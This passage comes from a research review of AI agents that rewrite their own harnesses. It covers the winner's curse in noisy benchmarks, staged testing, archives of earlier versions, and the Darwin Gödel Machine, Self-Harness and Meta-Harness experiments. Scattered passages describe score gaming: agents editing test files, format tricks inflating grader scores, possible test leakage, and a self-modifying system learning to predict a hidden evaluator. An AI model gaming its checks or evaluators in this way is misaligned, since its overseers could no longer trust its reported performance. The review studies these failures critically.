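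Probabilistic reasoning offers a more promising way out. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for it, but he did not prove that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts his observation and sketches such proofs for agents that maximise expected utility. The first is for an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in one enormous calculation. If only outward behaviour affects success, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. However, it has already decided everything its later self will do, so it never has to trust a decision it could not foresee.

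Demski and colleagues' second result covers an agent that decides one action at a time. It assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against one another, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try narrower assumptions, including one that limits each self-modification to a single response. These early results concern whether an agent would leave its own design unchanged, and they don't yet provide a way to recognise a better one. Current self-modifying agents avoid this problem by accepting changes based on test scores, but those scores are uncertain too.

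### Testing and the luck of the best version

Suppose a test has 50 tasks and a version of an agent has an independent 40% chance of solving each one. It will solve 20 on average, but the standard error of its score, which measures the typical effect of luck, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. Now suppose the agent produces 80 versions of itself, all exactly as good as the original. The best of 80 such scores lies on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 57%. The log would show an improvement of 17 points, although on new tasks the winner would again solve about 40%.

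| Tasks in the test | Standard error | Typical best score among 80 equal versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 57% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 48% |
| 800 | 1.7 points | 44% |
| 3,200 | 0.9 points | 42% |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Researchers would need about 4,200 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 40% and 43% at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number. Real benchmarks also contain some tasks that every version solves and others that none does, so chance affects scores less than in this example.

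The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it by letting small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four candidates, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions that every round reused. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 separate questions. The final version's score on the reused set was 13 to 20 points too high when that set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

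After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the current version. Having so few good proposals makes the winner's curse worse. A change that lowers true performance by one standard error will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and a loop that keeps anything with a higher score will adopt it.

Better measurement did not reliably produce better agents, though. Larger question sets led to larger real gains in classifying questions but not in solving school mathematics problems. The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did no better over whole runs than keeping the top scorer. If few of the proposed changes are good, choosing among them more carefully can prevent some damage but can't produce more good ones.

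In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) place more of the blame on selection. They tested seven methods for evolving instructions, memories and harnesses around fixed models, in 1,030 independent runs. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they compared candidate skills (reusable written instructions). Choosing the candidate that scored higher in a single trial identified the better of two only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Using a language model as the judge did not help.

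Better candidates did exist. With a two-hour limit, attempts succeeded 49.2% of the time with a randomly chosen skill and 61.8% of the time with the strongest of 100 skills for each task. Most of that difference was luck, because picking the strongest of 100 equally good skills would have appeared to produce a gain only about 3 points smaller. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is identifying improvements, not proposing them. That fits the coin-flip result, but the real differences between skills were also small, and larger improvements would be easier to identify.

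The same problem affects comparisons between published methods. In 171 results from nine papers, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included a variance estimate. Zeng and colleagues calculate that confirming a lead of this size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 independent runs of each method. Generating edits with few resources is therefore not enough to satisfy premise 3, because checking them may take far more.

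### Fresh tasks and staged tests

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen version on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a self-rewriting system that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. A hidden test stops being fresh once its results guide the search, so a system that repeatedly uses the same one to decide what to keep can gradually select for luck on that test too.

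Testing in stages reduces the amount of testing needed. In the example above, the system could test all 80 versions on the 50 tasks and then try the best five on 200 new tasks. If all the versions are equally good, the top score will be about 57% in the first stage and 44% in the second, and a final test of the winner on unused tasks will average 40%. But the first stage can eliminate real improvements. A version with a true success rate of 45% would reach the top five only about one time in five.

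Wu and colleagues use staged testing as a formal substitute for the Gödel machine's proofs. After a screening test that takes little compute, the system freezes the candidate and compares it with the current version on newly sampled data. Each comparison uses part of an error budget δ. If the kth comparison is wrong with probability at most δ/[k(k+1)], these probabilities add up to no more than δ, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is also at most δ, provided the sampling is valid and the measure of success stays the same.

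In a test on a small numerical problem, a system that adopted every change that passed screening accepted at least one unhelpful change in 76.5% of runs. The full procedure, which adds further checks to screening, made no such mistake in 2,000 runs but needed about nine times as many evaluations. It raised final performance only from 75.8% to 77.7%. In a version of the problem with a stricter accuracy requirement, screening alone made no mistakes, so the extra checks provided no benefit.

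The budget also makes later improvements harder to accept. If δ is 5%, the tenth comparison has an error allowance of only 0.045%. Wu and colleagues calculate that one modest improvement would have about a 29% chance of being accepted under the full 5% allowance, but only about a 5% chance at the tenth comparison. The safeguards could therefore stall a long series of small gains, which is all that the weak version of premise 5 requires, unless the system gathers more evidence for each change.

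*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better validation score is not enough if the agent keeps expanding the range of designs it can reach. It argues that this range must stay limited relative to the available data, because otherwise the agent can always reach more designs that happen to fit the test. This is a problem for the wider argument, which relies on a large space of designs to make general intelligence reachable.

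### Keeping weaker versions

A search that keeps only the best version can miss improvements even when its scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose an agent scores 50% and every small edit lowers its score. One of those edits replaces its memory system, which breaks some tools and lowers the score to 44%. Two repairs would then raise the score to 58%, but the search returns to the 50% version and discards the new memory system before trying them.

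An archive keeps earlier, weaker versions available as parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, stores earlier agents and can create new ones from them as well as from the current best agent. If the search reaches a dead end, it can return to a weaker ancestor and try a different direction. However, it uses some of its budget on versions that never lead to improvements, and it still has to choose which versions get more attempts.

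*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine selects parents by how well their descendants do instead of by their own scores. This suits an edit whose value appears only later, but the system has to produce and test some descendants before it can estimate that value well. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm also evaluates changes by what follows them, but within a single line of development. It periodically undoes self-modifications that have not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

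Neither method removes the problem of luck. *DarwinX* (2026) points out that the archive techniques come from searches with exact, repeatable scores, whereas an agent can get different results on the same tasks even when its model runs at its least random setting. An archive makes a single mistake less harmful because the older versions remain available, but the search can still waste many attempts on a version that scored well by luck. Picking the final agent from a large archive also brings back the winner's curse. An archive therefore mainly helps decide where to search next, and the final choice still needs a fresh test.

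### The need for a measure of success

All three rules need someone to define success first. The Gödel machine needs a formal utility function, a test needs a way to mark answers, and an archive needs scores for its agents or their descendants. Code is fairly easy to score automatically, but research judgement is much harder. A good research question may take years to produce results, and a failed experiment may have been worth trying. Long-term value to people is harder still to score, since people disagree about it and many of the consequences appear long after the system has to decide.

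EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, already had this difficulty. According to an early critique by Schmidhuber that Ren and colleagues cite, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

Even an apparently objective score can be a poor measure of improvement. Zeng and colleagues examined large reported gains and found that adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced about 90% of the gain. The sentence often just made answers fit the format the grader required. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) notes that a more effective search can raise a flawed score faster without producing the intended behaviour.

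Moser and colleagues show that a score can rise at every step while real performance falls, even if nothing in the system tries to game the score. Imagine an agent that can solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes it solve one task quickly but lose the ability to solve another. After five updates it scores five out of ten, but those five are the only tasks it can still solve. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. They leave open how fast the damage could grow if the system adapted to the schedule of those tests.

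Several proposals would let the evaluator change along with the system. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better by the standards of the old one. The original goal therefore constrains every later one, which is reassuring if that goal was right but a serious problem if the designers left something out. In Amin's system, the rules for accepting a change can themselves change if a gate one level up approves. That gate also needs rules, so the problem of choosing a standard remains at the higher level.

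Some environments, such as Clune's example, POET, generate new tasks as agents improve, which keeps the test from becoming too easy. They still need a rule for which tasks are worth having, because a task can be new and suitably difficult without teaching anything that people value. Scores on changing tests are also hard to compare. If version 2 beats version 1 on the old test and version 3 beats version 2 on the new one, we still don't know whether version 3 is better than version 1 on either test. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator outside the part of the system that can modify itself, and they require a separate justification for any change to the measure.

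Hiding the evaluator or adding randomness to its decisions can make it harder to predict. Moser and colleagues prove that neither removes the general limit on automatic gates, and a system that sees enough accepted and rejected changes can learn to predict a hidden evaluator. Their theorems do not cover gates that involve human judgement. People can revise a poor measure when they notice that it rewards the wrong thing, but they also make mistakes, and a system that needs their approval can accept changes only as fast as they can assess them.

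## How agents rewrite their own harness

A system that rewrites a harness needs an editable surface (the parts it may change), a proposer (the model or agent that suggests each change) and an evaluator (the tests or judge that score the changed version and determine whether it stays). Three experiments fill these roles differently. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a coding agent edit its own code and kept an archive of the results. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model repair the harness it was running in. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a strong coding agent to redesign harnesses for other models. The models' weights stayed fixed in all three.

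| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-Harness | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable surface | All of the agent's own Python code | Listed settings in one file, such as instructions, tools and run-time limits | A one-file Python program around the model |
| Proposer | OpenAI's o1 suggests a feature and the agent writes it | The same model, in its current harness | Claude Code running Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | Coding tasks, in stages of 10, 60 and 200 | Two sets of tasks, with no drop allowed on either | A set of search tasks |
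| Fixed parts | Weights, tests, archive and parent-selection code | Weights, tests, procedure for grouping failures and accepting edits | Weights, tests, search loop, Claude Code itself |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The search began with one deliberately simple agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. New agents then came from repeating five steps:

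1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to the weight w given below.
2. **Read a failure.** OpenAI's o1 model receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, its attempted solution and the test results. It suggests one general improvement, worded like a feature request on a software project.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
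4. **Test the child.** The child first attempts 10 tasks, which check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. **Store the child.** Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The weight in the first step is

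w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to build on the weaker one.

The agent did not do all of its own redesign, because the second step relied on a separate model, o1, to diagnose the agent's failures, and o1 never changed during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to the agent diagnosing its own failures. o1 also saw the benchmark's private tests, which could have let answers leak into the agent's code, but they found no sign of this in the logs and edits.

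After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. Each task gives the agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project, and the agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. OpenHands, an open-source agent that people had designed around the same model, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

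The team also ran the search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, using OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the exercises. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent solved about 14% of both (14.2% of the full set). The improvement on the full benchmark was therefore still large, but almost a third smaller than on the 50 tasks, as one would expect from the winner's curse. The 50.0% on SWE-bench is probably somewhat too high as well, but the team reports no similar check for it.

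One edit to the file tool shows what the agent was actually changing. In simplified form:

```
Before:  edit(path, file_text)
             write file_text over the whole file

After:   str_replace(path, old_str, new_str)
             count how often old_str occurs in the file
             if it occurs exactly once, put new_str in its place
             otherwise, return an error
```

With the original tool, an agent had to rewrite an entire 2,000-line file to fix one line, and any mistake could break unrelated code. The new tool changes only that line. It returns an error if the text to be replaced appears more than once, since it might otherwise change the wrong place.

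The best SWE-bench agent's code includes five other edits. One lets the agent view a range of lines, and another summarises old messages when a conversation becomes too long for the model. The remaining three concern repeated attempts. The agent tries again if its solution is empty or changes only test files. It produces up to three candidate solutions and keeps the one that does best on the project's existing tests. It also shows the model its earlier attempts before making another. These three edits make the agent use more computation on each task, so some of the improvement may come simply from trying more often.

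### What the ablations and transfer tests add

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time. Without the archive, the search always built on the latest working version and reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on the Polyglot subset. This is a rather weak baseline, because few engineers would keep building on a version that had just got worse. A search that always built on the best-scoring agent reached 39.7% and 30.0%. Two ancestors of the best agent found by the full method had scored below their own parents, so this greedy search would have missed that route.

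In another version, the original agent wrote every edit, so the editor never improved. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot. More than half of the full system's gain on each benchmark therefore came without any improvement in the editor. The rest may have come from better agents writing better edits. In the full system, about 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the editor stayed fixed.

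This comparison calls for caution. The full system cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench as the version with a fixed editor, which cost about $10,000. The full system's SWE-bench result also comes from a single run. On Polyglot, three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference there is probably not due to a lucky run.

The transfer tests used the best agent in settings where the search had not taken place:

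| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The first result is the most impressive, but with the original harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no better than its predecessor. This suggests that the crude tools were preventing the newer model from using its abilities, and removing such an obstacle can produce a very large gain.

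Transfer in the other direction was weak. SWE-bench tasks often require small changes in several existing files, while most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file from scratch, so a search on Polyglot rewards better editing tools less. Switching the Polyglot agent to either Claude model raised its score by only about one point. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unmodified starting agent gave 32.0%, slightly above the score o3-mini reached after 80 iterations of redesign. Premise 4 requires gains to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of work, but all of these tests involve programming.

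### Self-Harness

Self-Harness dispenses with the outside adviser and the archive. One model does the tasks and proposes the edits, and there is only one current harness at a time. Before starting, the researchers divide the tasks into a held-in set, whose records the model can learn from, and a held-out set, whose records it never sees. Each round has four steps:

1. The model attempts all the tasks in its current harness, twice each.
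2. The evaluation system labels every held-in failure with what the test rejected, what the agent had been doing, and how that behaviour contributed to the failure. Failures with identical labels form a group.
3. The same model, still in its current harness, receives a summary of the main groups and proposes several different edits. Each edit has to be small and aimed at one cause of failure.
4. The system tests each edit separately on both sets, merges the accepted edits into the harness and begins again.

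The grouping matters because the same symptom can have different causes. Two runs might both exceed the time limit, one because the agent kept repeating a failed command and the other because it started a huge download. A longer time limit might let the second run finish but would not help the first.

If Δin and Δout are the changes in the number of successes on the held-in and held-out sets, the system accepts an edit when

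Δin ≥ 0, Δout ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

The researchers tested the method with three models and three benchmarks. The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line tasks, were:

| Model | Held-in tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

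The held-out tasks help decide which edits survive, so they are not an independent final test. Hiding their records prevents the model from writing fixes for those tasks, but the system can still keep edits that do well on them by chance. Zhang and colleagues stress that no accepted edit lowered performance on either set of tasks, but the acceptance rule guarantees this.

The held-out set is also small. The percentages imply 21 tasks with two attempts at each, so MiniMax M2.5 went from 17 successes in 42 attempts to 26. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of each score would be between 7 and 8 points. An edit that had no effect would have a slightly better than even chance of scoring at least as well as before on each set, and would pass the whole rule more than a quarter of the time. MiniMax M2.5 also improved three times as much on the held-out tasks as on the tasks it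 learned from, which looks more like luck than unusually good generalisation. The Terminal-Bench gains are probably partly real, but their size is uncertain without a third set of tasks that played no role in the search.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, some gains are far too large to be luck. GLM-5's score rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out tasks. Under two new rules in its final harness, the agent had to read every page of records before changing anything, and return an empty answer when the user had asked for an action rather than information.

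The first rule is useful in real life. MiniMax M2.5 acquired a similar one, which helped in a task that involved collecting money from a group. The original agent requested payment from all seven people. The revised agent read the full list of transactions, found that four had already paid, and sent requests to the other three. The second rule seems to have more to do with the benchmark's conventions, since a person who asked for a payment would hardly call the job a failure because the agent added a sentence about it.

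Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, also had one model rewrite its own harness, but for text-based games. The strategy for making edits could also change, as in the related system Hyperagents, but a fixed outer program controlled that process. With a DeepSeek model, progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI, a game of simple instructions in a grid world, and by 33.0 points in the survival game Crafter. Progress did not improve in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Zhou concludes that redesign requires informative feedback and a model that is already capable enough.

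The model played with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and edited the harness with it switched on. This keeps the effect of extra reasoning during play from being mistaken for that of a better harness. However, a new harness could help by spelling out steps that the model would normally work out for itself, so the same edits might help less in ordinary use.

### Meta-Harness

In Meta-Harness, the coding agent Claude Code proposes new harnesses, and its main advantage is access to the full history of the search. The system keeps a folder for each harness it tests, with the code, the scores and detailed records of what the model did. Claude Code searches these folders with ordinary command-line tools, decides for itself what went wrong and writes new harnesses. A quick check rejects harnesses that don't run, and the system tests the rest. Claude Code can start from any earlier harness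 or combine several, because the system has no rule for choosing parents. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

This is external optimisation, because Claude Code never changes, even when the harness it is editing also runs on Opus 4.6.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the detailed records helped with text classification. When the proposer saw only code and scores, the median harness it produced was 34.6% accurate on the search tasks. Adding written summaries raised this only to 34.9%, while access to the full records raised it to 50.0%. Unlike a score, a record can show why a harness failed, such as the model never having seen the relevant example. In the largest experiment, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round.

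The classification search started from plain prompts, prompts with examples and two existing systems for managing memory. On separate test questions, the best new harness reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the stronger memory system, while using less than a quarter as much text. The new harness lists all the possible labels, then the most relevant past example of each, then pairs of very similar examples that have different labels. On nine datasets that the search had not used, it had a smaller lead over the same memory system, averaging 73.1% against 70.2%.

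For olympiad mathematics, the proposer designed a program that finds helpful solved problems in a collection of over 500,000. The program sorts each new problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other, and searches differently for each category. Average accuracy across five models, four of which were not used in designing the program, rose from 34.1% without any retrieved problems to 38.8%. A standard keyword search achieved 37.5%, so most of the gain came from retrieving solved problems at all.

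The Terminal-Bench experiment began with two strong open harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Opus 4.6, the final harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. Another team's agent had the top score for that model, 81.8%. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the final harness scored 37.6%, two points above the next-best agent. But the search and the final scoring used the same 89 tasks. The 1.7-point lead over Terminus-KIRA amounts to one or two tasks, and picking the best-scoring harness could easily produce a lead that small by chance. The team checked the code for answers to specific tasks, but that can't detect edits that were kept because they happened to score well.

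According to the search log, the proposer's first two harnesses each combined a plausible bug fix with new instructions to clean up files, and both scored below the 64.4% baseline. The proposer inferred that the instructions had lowered the scores by leading the agent to delete files it still needed. It tested one set of fixes without them, and the score recovered to 63.3%. Three more attempts to change the instructions or control code also failed. The seventh harness, which became the best in the run, kept the existing code and added a step at the start that lists the available files, programming languages and installation tools. This saves the agent two to four steps of exploration, which matters most on tasks that need unusual software.

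A rival team has since tested Meta-Harness under stricter conditions. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used separate tasks for proposing edits, choosing between harnesses and final testing. On SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, the three sets of tasks came from different software projects. Meta-Harness scored 53.2% on GAIA2, a benchmark that simulates a smartphone assistant, compared with 53.0% for the unmodified agent. It scored 35.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, slightly below the unmodified agent's 37.3%, and 43.3% on 40 Terminal-Bench tasks, above the unmodified agent's 40.0%.

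These results are a useful warning about reusing the same tasks, but they come from a team with a competing method. The team had to adapt Meta-Harness to GAIA2, and its main comparison used one search per method for each benchmark. The team's system, AutoSaddler, reached 62.0%, 46.9% and 50.0%. In a repeat on GAIA2, it reached 58.6% and again clearly beat the other methods. AutoSaddler scores promising edits on a development set and reviews what each edit fixed or broke. Without these safeguards, its GAIA2 score fell to 50.6%, below that of the agent it started with.

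### Changes during a task and use outside research

Some agents change their harness without a separate search. Live-SWE-agent changes its tools while working on a task, and Zhou groups it with other systems that adapt during deployment. Such an agent might write a script that finds one kind of error in a large codebase, then use it for the rest of the task. This can suit unusual tasks for which no general tool exists. However, the agent can judge whether the tool helps only from the current task.

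There is still little evidence of use outside research, and most of it comes from developers. Strands Agents' *Introducing Harness Optimizer* describes an open-source tool that adjusts an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and skills. The developers argue that tuning by hand doesn't scale, because an agent improves only when a person notices a pattern in its failures. That is a sensible reason to build the tool, but it doesn't show that the resulting agents work better. *Don't Train the Model* describes similar benefits, such as the harness repairing a badly formed tool call or checking the output before a run ends.

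Controlled studies are less encouraging. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares automatic redesign with using more computation on each task, under equal budgets, and tests the new harnesses on tasks from the same benchmark that the search had not used. According to Zhou's summary, redesign may fail to beat the simpler method and can severely overfit, improving scores on the search tasks but not on others. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) finds that overfitting or extra computation explains a large share of the gains in many settings.

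### Edits that recur

Although these systems search in different ways, they often arrive at similar changes:

| Kind of edit | Examples |
|---|---|
| More precise tools | Replacing an exact piece of text instead of a whole file (Darwin Gödel Machine) |
| Better information at the start | Listing the available files and languages (Meta-Harness); checking for missing software (Self-Harness) |
| Control of memory and context | Summarising old messages (Darwin Gödel Machine); selecting past examples (Meta-Harness) |
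| Checks before finishing | Rejecting empty solutions (Darwin Gödel Machine); running the most relevant test (Self-Harness) |
| Escape from unproductive loops | Changing approach after 50 tool messages; never repeating an identical failed command (Self-Harness) |
| Repeated attempts | Producing up to three solutions and testing each (Darwin Gödel Machine) |

Most of these are ordinary good practice in software engineering, which helps explain why the gains vary so much. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Self-Harness both started from deliberately minimal harnesses that lacked many of these features. On Terminal-Bench, Meta-Harness started from designs that people had already refined, and it improved on the better of them by less than two points with Opus 4.6. This weakens the case for premise 1, because catching up with good human design does not show that human design was the limit.

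The edits also differ in whether they change code or only wording. In AutoSaddler's unguided search on GAIA2, 91.5% of the edits changed only text, such as instructions or tool descriptions. When Park and colleagues steered the search towards code, 83% of new tools and 71% of changes to the agent's main loop improved results on the small batch of tasks that had prompted them. Code edits fixed about as many failures as text edits (55% against 58%) but broke fewer tasks that had previously worked (8% against 17%).

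Code edits can still do a lot of damage if they affect something the agent uses constantly. In the version of AutoSaddler without safeguards, one edit added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the normal messaging tool. The agent then failed 22% of the development tasks it had previously solved, up from 8%.

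## Whether a better harness adds ability or draws out what the model already has

Premise 4 requires the gains from self-redesign to carry over to tasks that the search did not use. To become generally intelligent, a system would also have to do things it previously could not do at all. A higher score doesn't show this, because it can come from elicitation (succeeding more often at tasks the system could already do) as well as from expansion (succeeding at tasks it could not do before).

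### Counting the tasks within reach

An average success rate of 50% could mean that an agent always solves half of its tasks, or that it solves every task half of the time. To tell the difference, researchers run the agent many times on each task and estimate pass@k, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

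where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n recorded ones, are all failures. It is zero if fewer than k attempts failed. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. At k = 1 this is the ordinary success rate, and at large k it measures coverage, meaning how many of the tasks the agent can solve at all.

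Suppose an agent attempts each of ten tasks ten times. In its original harness, it solves eight of the tasks three times each and never solves the other two. In a tuned harness, it solves five tasks nine times each and never solves the rest. For k = 3, each of the eight tasks solved in the original harness contributes 1 − C(7, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120 ≈ 0.71, so the average over all ten tasks is 57%.

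| Attempts (k) | Original harness | Tuned harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 45% |
| 2 | 43% | 50% |
| 3 | 57% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 50% |

The tuned harness nearly doubles the ordinary success rate, but three tasks that the agent could sometimes solve are now out of reach.

Coverage is only an approximate measure of ability. If an agent solves a task once in a thousand attempts on average, there is an 88% chance that 128 attempts will all fail, so a task that looks newly solvable may have been solvable before, but only rarely. Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage when a task has few possible answers.

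Shah and Kathrotia use a similar idea to decide what needs repair. If a model solves a task on at least one retry, or its reasoning identifies the right fix but a tool then fails, they attribute the failure to the harness. If every run fails even though the tools worked, they treat the failure as a limit of the model and don't change the harness.

### Higher success rates, similar coverage

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured pass@k before and after Meta-Harness optimised a model's harness, with Claude Opus 5 proposing the changes. It also compared the model in the optimised harness with a stronger system in the original one, either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning.

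One of their benchmarks, LawBench, asks for the criminal charges in a legal case. They tested OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which have roughly 20 and 120 billion weights, on 100 cases:

| Model and harness | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20B, original | 18.86% | 53% |
| 20B, tuned | 44.00% | 56% |
| 120B, original | 27.95% | 60% |
| 120B, tuned | 38.66% | 59% |

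With one attempt, the tuned 20B model beats the untuned 120B model by 16.05 points. The lead disappears by the eleventh attempt, and at 64 the 20B model trails by four points.

The small model could solve 53 cases before tuning. After tuning, it could still solve 49 of them, along with seven new ones. The success rate rose by 25.14 points, 21.02 of which came from the 49 cases, so most of the improvement came from drawing out ability the model already had. The seven new cases don't look like flukes, though. They added 4.64 points out of a possible seven, so the tuned system solved them about two times in three on average.

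The results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, support the same conclusion. After tuning, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, did better than the untuned Qwen3-32B on single attempts. But on hard questions, its coverage at 128 attempts was 70.73% before tuning and between 70.73% and 73.17% after, compared with 78.05% for the larger model. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions. The success rate on hard test questions rose from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost equal to the larger model's, but coverage stayed at 73.17%. The percentages imply that there were only 41 hard questions, so the larger model's lead in coverage is two or three questions.

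There is clearer evidence on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, that tuning the harness expands the set of tasks a model can solve. Given 128 attempts at each hard task, GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.54% of them at least once before tuning and 88.89% to 92.06% after it, a gain of roughly four to six tasks out of 63. However, the same model also reached 92.06% in the original harness when it reasoned for longer.

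The tuned classification harness did worse than the original on new subjects. On three datasets that the search had not used, its coverage at 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower, even though both harnesses received labelled examples from the new subjects. The tuned code chose its instructions based on the number and length of the labels. One set of instructions allowed several answers, which suits LawBench because a defendant can face several charges. But the code also chose those instructions for a banking dataset that accepts only one answer per question.

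### What new information can add

Kim and colleagues also describe a question that an agent failed in all 128 runs with its original harness but answered correctly in 122 of 128 with a tuned one. The question, from HotpotQA, was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, and the agent needed an article on George Litto to answer it. The original harness used its second search to repeat the question and never found the article. The tuned harness searched for the name that the first search had turned up, and found the article in 125 runs. Because the original search tool had worked properly and every run had failed, someone applying Shah and Kathrotia's rule could easily have blamed the model.

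If a fact is missing from both a model's fixed weights and its input, more attempts will only produce more guesses. A harness can fetch the fact and add it to the input. The model may then need only an ability it already has, such as reading a short passage.

Jin, Du and colleagues measured this effect in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), using SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The small model Qwen3.5-9B answered 5.0% of the questions correctly. Written guidance built from facts in the agent's own training data raised this only to 6.3%. When the model could request information and received passages from the questions' cited sources, accuracy rose to 60.0%. With passages attached to every question, it reached 72.0%. Real searches would be harder, because nobody knows in advance which source has the answer. Still, an agent that can search, run programs or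 carry out experiments can do things that the model could not do from its weights alone.

A harness can also help a model handle longer tasks by dividing them into pieces. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness that stores a long text outside the model. The model writes a program that sends short pieces of the text to fresh model calls, so each call receives a familiar kind of input even if the whole task is new. After training on short tasks, the model in this harness could handle versions up to 64 times longer, while the model without the harness improved less. The training changed the model's weights, so the result doesn't show what editing the harness alone would achieve. Dividing a task also helps only if the model can do the pieces.

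Some theoretical work also supports the view that a harness can add ability. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a setting in which a model provably cannot learn to do alone what it does with its harness.

### Repaired mistakes, shortcuts and retries

In coding experiments, much of the gain from a better harness comes from avoiding mistakes. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same redesign procedure to eight programming languages and three models. The new harnesses mainly stopped agents from editing test files, submitting code that didn't compile, or submitting without running the relevant test. The models could already avoid all of these mistakes. Python tasks had the fewest of them and showed no gain. Among the kinds of failure that Yang and colleagues could detect automatically, every repair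 they found was one the model could have produced without the new harness.

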